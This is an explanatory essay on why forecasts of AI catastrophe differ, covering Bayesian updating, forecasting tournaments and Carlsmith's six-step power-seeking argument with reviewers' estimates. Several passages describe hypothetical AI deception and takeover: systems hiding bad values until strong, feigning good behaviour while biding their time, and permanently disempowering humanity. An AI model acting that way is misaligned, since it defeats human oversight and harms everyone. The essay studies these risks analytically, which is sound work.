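# Locating the cruxes behind divergent AI catastrophe estimates

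## Why two figures for the same AI risk can differ

A risk figure for artificial intelligence, often called p(doom), is a stated probability that a defined AI-caused catastrophe happens by a stated date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures of 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, about 50% for the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. There is no standard method for producing a figure, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. People base their figures on theoretical arguments and their own expectations about technology and society.

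In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups in 2023 how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. After weeks on the question, the median answer was 20% in the concerned group, made up of specialists, and 0.12% in the skeptical group, made up mainly of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts). The first figure is about 170 times the second.

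### Odds, priors and Bayes factors

A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, or 25 chances for and 75 against. Odds are less familiar than percentages, but they make the effect of evidence easy to calculate.

At the start of the 2023 study, the median concerned participant gave existential catastrophe a 25% chance. The researchers also asked for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of catastrophe if, by 2030, at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia have declared war on each other and stayed at war for a year. The median answer was 40%. The median probability of such a war was 11.5%. For the sake of the example, we can treat these medians as the views of one forecaster.

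Her 25% is the prior, the probability she starts from before the evidence under discussion counts. If the war breaks out she moves to 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. Her odds have doubled, and that multiplier of 2 is the Bayes factor of the news:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Her figures imply both probabilities. War and catastrophe together have a probability of 11.5% × 40% = 4.6%, and she gives catastrophe 25%, so the probability of war if catastrophe is coming is 4.6% / 25% = 18.4%. War without catastrophe has a probability of 6.9%, so the probability of war if catastrophe is not coming is 6.9% / 75% = 9.2%. The first is twice the second, so the factor is 2. If 2030 passes without such a war, that is weaker evidence in the other direction,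 and her figure for catastrophe falls to about 23%.

A second forecaster, who starts at 0.12%, hears the same news of war and accepts the same factor of 2. His odds double from roughly 1:832 to 1:416, and his estimate rises from 0.12% to 0.24%. The two forecasters agree on how much the war should change the odds, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40. To get from 0.12% to 20%, he would need evidence with a combined Bayes factor of about 208, or nearly eight doublings. So a person with a low prior can take several pieces of evidence seriously and still seem, to someone with a high prior, to be ignoring them.

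### Where a gap can come from

Any of the following can separate two figures, and usually more than one is at work.

- The outcome or the date differs. One person counts any permanent loss of human control over AI, while the other counts only extinction before 2100.
- Both people accept the same chain of steps but put different probabilities on them. The two groups in the 2023 study almost agreed that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (88% and 90%), and parted over how often such systems would develop goals that lead to extinction.
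- The lists of steps differ. Some skeptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe damage, a step that an argument about intelligence alone leaves out.
- One side has private evidence, meaning information that the other has not seen. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put extinction within a decade above 10% in September 2026, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported, and an outsider cannot tell how much of that figure rests on what Anthropic's staff can see and the public cannot.
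- The priors differ. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, the concerned group from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.
- Trust in the argument differs. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with many logical steps, and the skeptics doubted that such arguments say much about the future of AI or of anything else.
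- Motives or group loyalty bend the figure. Hubinger's warning came when a planned sale of Anthropic's shares to the public was weeks away, and according to Axios many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

Priors are hard to settle because superhuman AI has no clear precedent. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects competing reference classes, which are sets of past cases that might supply a starting rate. The two groups of 2023 had in effect picked different reference classes, and nothing in the history of AI requires either group to switch.

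Differences in motive may also explain why figures differ, but this is easier to allege than to demonstrate. The best evidence comes from *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran an earlier forecasting tournament in which neither side persuaded the other. They suggest that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, because the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The first finding would also appear if those people expected the danger to arrive late. The second is harder to explain without such a motive. But loyalty may not be the reason people rely on their peers. In the 2023 study, people in both groups expected to change their figures if peers they trusted did,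 and Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a peer's change of mind would signal new information.

Two people can care very differently about extinction and still give it the same probability, so the list does not include values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about morals, though an analysis of public statements cannot identify reasons that people keep private.

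### How the definition moves the figure

The organisers of the earlier tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Each group's figure for extinction was a quarter or less of its figure for catastrophe, even though nobody's view of AI changed between the two questions.

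Estimates also differ depending on whether they count loss of control without mass death. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a guess at what would follow if misaligned AIs, systems that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. The guess is that literal extinction would be about 25% likely and that about half of all living people would die in expectation. The main reason it isn't higher is that keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint motive might be enough. (A reader replied that the chance of even a faint motive was 10–15% at most.) On the essay's guess, someone who puts AI takeover at 20% should put extinction by that route at 5%, and could honestly give either number when asked for a p(doom). Someone whose 20% refers to extinction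 would have to put takeover at 80%, unless they are also counting other routes to extinction.

The 2023 study used a strict definition. Short of extinction, a collapse counted only if world population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems hold all the power and billions of people live on under them would count as no catastrophe at all. The same participants also answered questions about wider outcomes:

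| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 |
| Over 60% of humanity dead within a five-year period, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, population halved, or very low human well-being, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | about 5 |
| The same cluster within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Differences in definition clearly explain much of the gap between the estimates, but not all of it. The estimates still differ 32-fold for the deaths of most people, an outcome that doesn't depend on whether a few survive. The two groups nearly agree in the last row but differ on timing, since the concerned group placed most of its 40% before 2100 and the skeptics spread theirs over centuries.

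A single group's estimates also vary with the date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, assuming rapid AI progress, was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Their median for an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, with no assumption about progress, was 62%.

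Public debate mixes estimates of different outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, whereas Hubinger's similar figure was for the death of everyone. Axios set Hinton's 10–20% estimate for extinction beside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% estimate that things go "really, really badly". *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes a much higher figure to Hinton, 50%, and we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether he was estimating a different outcome or had changed his mind.

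Reporting the mean of a survey's answers instead of the median can triple the figure. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers to that wording, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

### Cruxes and adversarial collaboration

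Once two people have agreed on which outcome and date they are estimating, they can look for the cause of any remaining gap. A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change someone's risk figure, or the gap between two people's figures. The term comes from "double crux", an exercise that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, devised for pairs who disagree. Suppose one person wants school uniforms and the other does not. They look for a second statement on which they differ, perhaps that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. It must matter enough that either person would change sides on uniforms if they turned out to be wrong about it. Ideally it is also easier to check than the original question. If it is not, they repeat the search, starting from the new statement. CFAR's instructions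 tell the pair to define their terms first. Many disagreements end there, which CFAR counts as a success.

Hardly any forecaster would move from 20% to 0.12% because of a single answer, so Rosenberg and colleagues used a less strict test for cruxes. They looked for the questions that would shift a forecast most in expectation, taking into account both the size of the shift and the probability of the answer that causes it.

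An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people with opposing views decide in advance what would count as evidence between them. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the idea to a dispute with Anne Treisman, his wife and fellow researcher, about the role of attention in a visual effect. Each designed experiments that the other accepted beforehand as a fair test. Neither changed their mind. Whoever lost found a reason, within minutes, why the result fitted their theory after all, an effect Kahneman called the 15-IQ-point benefit of seeing the result.

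Kahneman later coined the term "adversarial collaboration" and, after a tense project with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, published a protocol that allows for this. A mediator keeps the records. The participants accept at the outset that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more experiment. Kahneman still expected few participants to change their minds. On this account, the benefit is that opponents test the weak points that a theory's supporters avoid, usually unknowingly. Psychologists can run their deciding experiment within months, but nobody can do that for extinction by 2100, so an adversarial collaboration about AI depends on finding cruxes that resolve much sooner.

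### Why the cause is worth more than an average

A regulator deciding on a model's release, or a reviewer checking a company's risk report, may have both figures. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, another respectable method, gives 1.7%. Averaging helps when forecasters answer the same question and make independent mistakes, but the regulator or reviewer does not yet know whether that is true here.

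Knowing why two figures differ helps a regulator decide what to do. If the figures describe different outcomes, the regulator can ask again with one definition. If one side has seen test results that the other has not, the regulator can demand them. A dispute over one step may justify paying for an experiment. An experiment probably won't resolve a difference in priors, so in that case it makes sense to look for measures that are defensible at both figures.

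In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suspects that loose terminology explains part of the gap. Lohn divides a forecaster's judgment into three shares that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The stated probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two. A skeptic with shares of 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 reports 0.1%, while a concerned forecaster with 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 reports 25%. Both are equally certain that catastrophe will happen, and they differ only in how certain they are that it will not. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, and grants that the groups of 2023 probably did disagree about the case for catastrophe as well. A regulator can find out by asking each forecaster, as Lohn recommends, how strong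 the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

The gap may not matter for some decisions. One participant in the 2023 study thought that policy should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, since both are far too high. That argument is persuasive for cheap precautions, but less so for a measure like a long international halt to AI development, which a government might accept at a 20% risk and refuse at 0.12%.

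## The 2022 forecasting tournament that measured the gap

Before 2022, most estimates of AI risk came from individual authors or from surveys that people filled in quickly. No superforecasters had published estimates made with a reward for accuracy. To collect some, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13% in the previous section come from this tournament. Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of FRI's other summaries swap these numbers, which cannot be right because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Many of the experts specialised in nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general, and only about 30 forecast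 as AI experts.

The organisers hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years accurately share a particular view of the next eighty years.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

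1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their answers, and each team compiled a page of the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for the higher and lower forecasts it found plausible.

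In the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers announced a competition in both accuracy and persuasiveness. Accuracy is easy to reward on a question that resolves in two years, but not on one that resolves in 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. The reward on the long-range questions therefore depended on how well participants understood other people's views, regardless of how accurate their own forecasts were.

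### The forecasts

Catastrophe again means the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and FRI counted an event as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, in another summary written with FRI, gives the medians for AI at three dates:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
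| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. So part of the dispute is about timing, as it was in the 2023 study.

The threshold of 5,000 survivors also shaped the arguments. Several teams thought it would be extraordinarily hard to leave so few people alive, and pointed to the two million who live in the Sahara and to isolated tribes that an AI would have little reason to hunt down. These are reasons to doubt extinction, but they are much weaker reasons to doubt that 10% of humanity could die. They are no reason to doubt a future in which people survive but AI systems hold the power, which the tournament's questions did not cover.

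Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4%, and pathogens slightly less likely than AI, at 1.8%. For extinction they put AI first at 0.38%, well ahead of nuclear weapons at 0.074% and pathogens at 0.012%. (FRI's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, so the figures for pathogens come from a survey after the tournament.)

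In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), FRI reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the ratios between their extinction estimates were almost the same for both risks. Nuclear experts put extinction by nuclear war at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' figure, and for AI the ratio was eight. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease, so some of the disagreement about AI may be about how fragile the world is.

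The experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other causes outside human control at about 0.004%. Karger's explanation is that past data supply a base rate for such events. This fits the experts' greater pessimism about nuclear war and advanced AI, which have no comparable record. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common (about 42%, against 9% of the superforecasters).

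All of these small percentages are sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds and gave different example probabilities. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could exceed an eightfold gap.

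### Four months of argument

Neither side persuaded the other, even though, as Karger and colleagues point out, participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Avital Morris, writing with FRI, says the organisers had expected debate to make the forecasts converge, but on the most disputed questions, such as extinction from AI by 2100, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the spread of estimates for the date of the first advanced AI system narrowed by 38% among superforecasters and widened by 35% among AI experts, although only nine AI experts answered.

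One explanation, offered by people from both camps, is that many participants never properly engaged with the other side's arguments. A superforecaster who was worried about AI recalled that many others saw recent progress as the same hype that had preceded earlier disappointments, and would not look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. A participant with the opposite view complained that most of the worried camp knew machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with serious critics.

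The tournament's format made debate harder. In replies to FRI's announcement, participants described slow comment threads, hastily written notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so some teams may have had few experts left to argue with.

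These criticisms are fair, and they make the tournament's failure to produce agreement less surprising, but they do not show that better discussion would have closed the gap. In FRI's 2023 follow-up study, participants spent weeks discussing only AI and still ended far apart.

### Agreement about the near term

The experts expected AI to improve faster than the superforecasters did, but this seems to explain only part of the gap, because the median superforecaster also expected advanced AI this century. The median expert expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the median superforecaster by 2060. Such a system had to, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human. Experts thought an AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters thought this would happen by 2050. Experts gave an 87% chance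 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 75%.

Karger also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference in what they expected over the next few years. FRI had included the short-run questions partly as early warnings, but as Morris points out, if people who are worried about 2100 and people who are not expect the same things by 2030, we can't learn which of them is right from what happens by then. In the previous section's terms, a result that both sides consider equally likely has a Bayes factor of 1.

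Economic growth looked like an exception. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2.75%. Karger sees a key mechanism here, since someone may expect very capable AI and still think that regulation and slow adoption will spread its effects over decades. That is plausible, but the 25% is the median of five people's forecasts. When FRI asked 23 AI experts the same question after the tournament, their median was 5%, compared with 3% for superforecasters.

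An inconsistency in the same survey is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as precise. Superforecasters gave such growth a 3.8% chance of happening by 2070 but a 3% chance of happening by 2100. These estimates cannot both be right, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

### The scoring of 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored them. Experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. FRI reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median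 participant.

Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Cautious forecasts score well on such questions, and forecasters have little chance to show insight. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extending the trend.

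The AI questions were harder. Three were about how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median forecast was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

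| Outcome that occurred | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

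### Whose figure for 2100 to trust

The four AI outcomes give some reason to think that the superforecasters misjudged AI and that their 0.38% deserves less trust than the experts' 3%. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. They are far from independent, since the same advances in language models lie behind all four, so the real factor is much smaller, though it still favours the experts.

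But it favours their picture of progress, and the figure for extinction also depends on what happens once powerful AI exists. The survey after the tournament gives a rough way to separate the two, because FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, superforecasters had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and AI experts at 2%, a ninefold gap. On the assumption that general AI arrives, the figures rose to 1% and 6%, which is still a sixfold gap. So if the superforecasters were to concede the whole point about timing, they would remain below where the experts started. (Even the rise may be partly an artefact. The later question asked about human extinction without naming a cause, and in the tournament superforecasters and experts had given 1% and 6% for extinction from all causes together.)

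FRI also found that, across all participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had predicted an unclear result a year earlier, reasoning that the short-run questions measured specific indicators that have little to do with how regulation and society respond over decades. With 38 questions, many of them easy, the scoring could have missed a modest link, but it does rule out the claim that the tournament's best forecasters were clearly on one side.

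Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will not settle much either. If none has happened by 2030, that would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% by a Bayes factor of only about 1.003. Reaching 2100 without extinction from AI would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of just 1.03.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, offers another way to choose between the groups, and it supports the lower figures. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%. However, that fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. Nobody yet knows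 whether people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about events decades away.

Averaging the two medians isn't safe either, because the truth may not lie between them. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and some of the most worried experts may have skipped the tournament to work on the risks instead. Both medians could also be too high if people cannot tell one chance in a million from one in a thousand.

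The 2025 scoring justifies correcting the superforecasters' timelines, and anyone who relied on their low figure mainly because they expected slow progress should raise it. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. A yes would surprise the superforecasters even more than the Olympiad medal did, but it would not settle what such systems go on to do.

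## Carlsmith's six-step argument and the reviewers who re-estimated it

Everyone in the tournament gave a single probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Two people can give similar probabilities for very different reasons. For example, one may doubt that powerful AI is coming, while the other expects it soon and trusts people to control it. Decomposition shows where they disagree by having each person assign a probability to every step of the same argument.

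### Bostrom and Goertzel on one fault tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, believed they were the first to try this on AI far more capable than humans. They compared Nick Bostrom, who warned of catastrophe in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had published two replies. Their model was a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace the causes of a failure. Catastrophe requires six conditions to all hold, so its probability is the product of six probabilities. They set three of these to 100% for convenience: that such an AI is possible, that someone builds it and it improves itself, and that no other agent deters it. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the other three.

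| Step | Bostrom | Goertzel | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% | Whether an AI could hide bad values until it is strong, or would give itself away first |
| Humans fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% | Whether human values are extremely hard to teach, or only somewhat harder than other concepts |
| The AI does not acquire safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% | Whether an AI would protect its original goals, or drift towards values that all advanced minds share |
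| Product | 51% | 10% | |

Most of the fivefold gap comes from the two steps about goals. But Baum and colleagues inferred these numbers from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings. They said they put little effort into the estimates and warned that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The tree is therefore good evidence of where the published arguments diverge, but its numbers are poor evidence of how much they diverge.

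It also connects the dispute to a decision about how strictly to confine such an AI. Bostrom wanted its developers to work in isolation, while Goertzel thought contact with many people would make it safer. In the model, strict confinement makes containment more likely to succeed but may deprive the AI of examples it could learn human values from. How strict to be depends on the size of each effect, which Baum and colleagues did not try to estimate.

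### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a six-step argument about AI that gains power over people against its designers' intentions. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave his own probability for each step. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, and it understands reasonably well what it could achieve by gaining power over humans.

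Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have come true, and the whole chain must be complete by 2070.

1. **Timelines, 65%.** It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives, 80%.** There are strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith's doubt is that collections of specialised systems, which don't plan in this sense, might do the same work.
3. **Alignment difficulty, 40%.** It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. Carlsmith found this hard to judge. Developers might be able to train out most power-seeking, and tests might expose much of the rest.
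4. **High-impact failures, 65%.** Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He expected smaller accidents first, and people might respond to them in time.
5. **Disempowerment, 40%.** The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the world could suffer that much damage and still recover control.
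6. **Catastrophe, 95%.** This loss of power is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He had called the original figure unstable. The total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for every step, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

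### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to estimate the same steps and published twelve of their reviews. The reviewers included four academic philosophers, Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace. They also included Nate Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

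Open Philanthropy then funded the forecasting company Good Judgment to put nearly the same questions to superforecasters. The forecasters first answered alone and later challenged one another on a shared platform. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
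|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
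| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% (five steps) | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
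| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | >77% |

The stated totals range from 1 in 5 million to more than 77%. Five of them, from the superforecasters' 1% to Nanda's 9%, fall within the range over which Carlsmith's own central estimate varied, so the differences among those five are not good evidence of deep disagreement.

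Comparing the individual steps sometimes reverses the disagreement that the totals suggest. Wallace's total is less than half of Carlsmith's because he gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. If they do become feasible, his answers imply a 17% chance that they disempower humanity, while Carlsmith's imply 8%. Someone who now thinks the Timelines step is nearly certain, given the progress in AI since 2021, would therefore get a higher risk from Wallace's other answers than from Carlsmith's.

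### Each step's share of a gap

Since each total is a product, the ratio of two totals is the product of the ratios at each step, and logarithms turn this into a sum. Suppose two people have totals P and Q, and give step i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. Then

ln(P/Q) = ln(p₁/q₁) + ln(p₂/q₂) + … + ln(p₆/q₆)

Dividing each term on the right by ln(P/Q) gives that step's share of the gap. Here is the full calculation for Carlsmith and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose product is about a tenth of Carlsmith's:

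| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | ln(ratio) | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 2.60 | 0.956 | 42% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 2.00 | 0.693 | 30% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 1.90 | 0.642 | 28% |
| Total | 5.14% | 0.52% | 9.88 | 2.291 | 100% |

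The effect of changing one estimate, measured in percentage points, depends on the order in which the estimates are changed. Starting from Carlsmith's figures, changing Timelines to 25% first lowers his total by 3.2 points, but changing it last, after Disempowerment and Catastrophe, lowers it by only 0.8 points. The logarithmic shares are the same in any order.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, named correction (whether people could stop misbehaving AI systems) and catastrophe as his two main disagreements with Carlsmith. Together they account for 58% of the gap between their estimates, but the largest single share comes from timelines, which he did not name as a main disagreement.

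The written exchange between Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith clarifies their disagreement about correction more than their numbers do. Aschenbrenner expected a misaligned AI to emerge in a world full of other advanced systems that would keep it in check, much as rival states check China and society checks Amazon. Carlsmith replied that rivalry among powerful agents does not protect a weaker party, since humans constantly compete with one another and chimpanzees still have no power. He thought the question was whether people, with whatever AI tools they can really control, would stay competitive with the systems they cannot control. That question is more precise than the Disempowerment step, and the two men answer it differently. Aschenbrenner also said his estimate could change substantially with research into how likely it is that many AI systems would deceive people in the same way for years,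 or that one system's abilities would leap ahead very suddenly. Carlsmith did not think his argument needed either scenario.

Ben Garfinkel's total, 0.4%, is close to Aschenbrenner's, but he reaches it differently. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith give the same estimate for alignment difficulty, whereas that step accounts for 39% of the gap between Garfinkel and Carlsmith. In his answers to the same questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel argued that human evolution often rewarded violence and manipulation, but people training an AI would almost never reward them. Training could turn a harmless assistant into one that tries to seize power only if the trainers kept approving of worse and worse behaviour. Carlsmith replied that he worried less about visibly bad behaviour than about good behaviour from a system that is biding its time, since training would reward that too.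 An experiment that could distinguish such behaviour from sincere good behaviour would directly address their disagreement, but would mostly not address the one between Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith.

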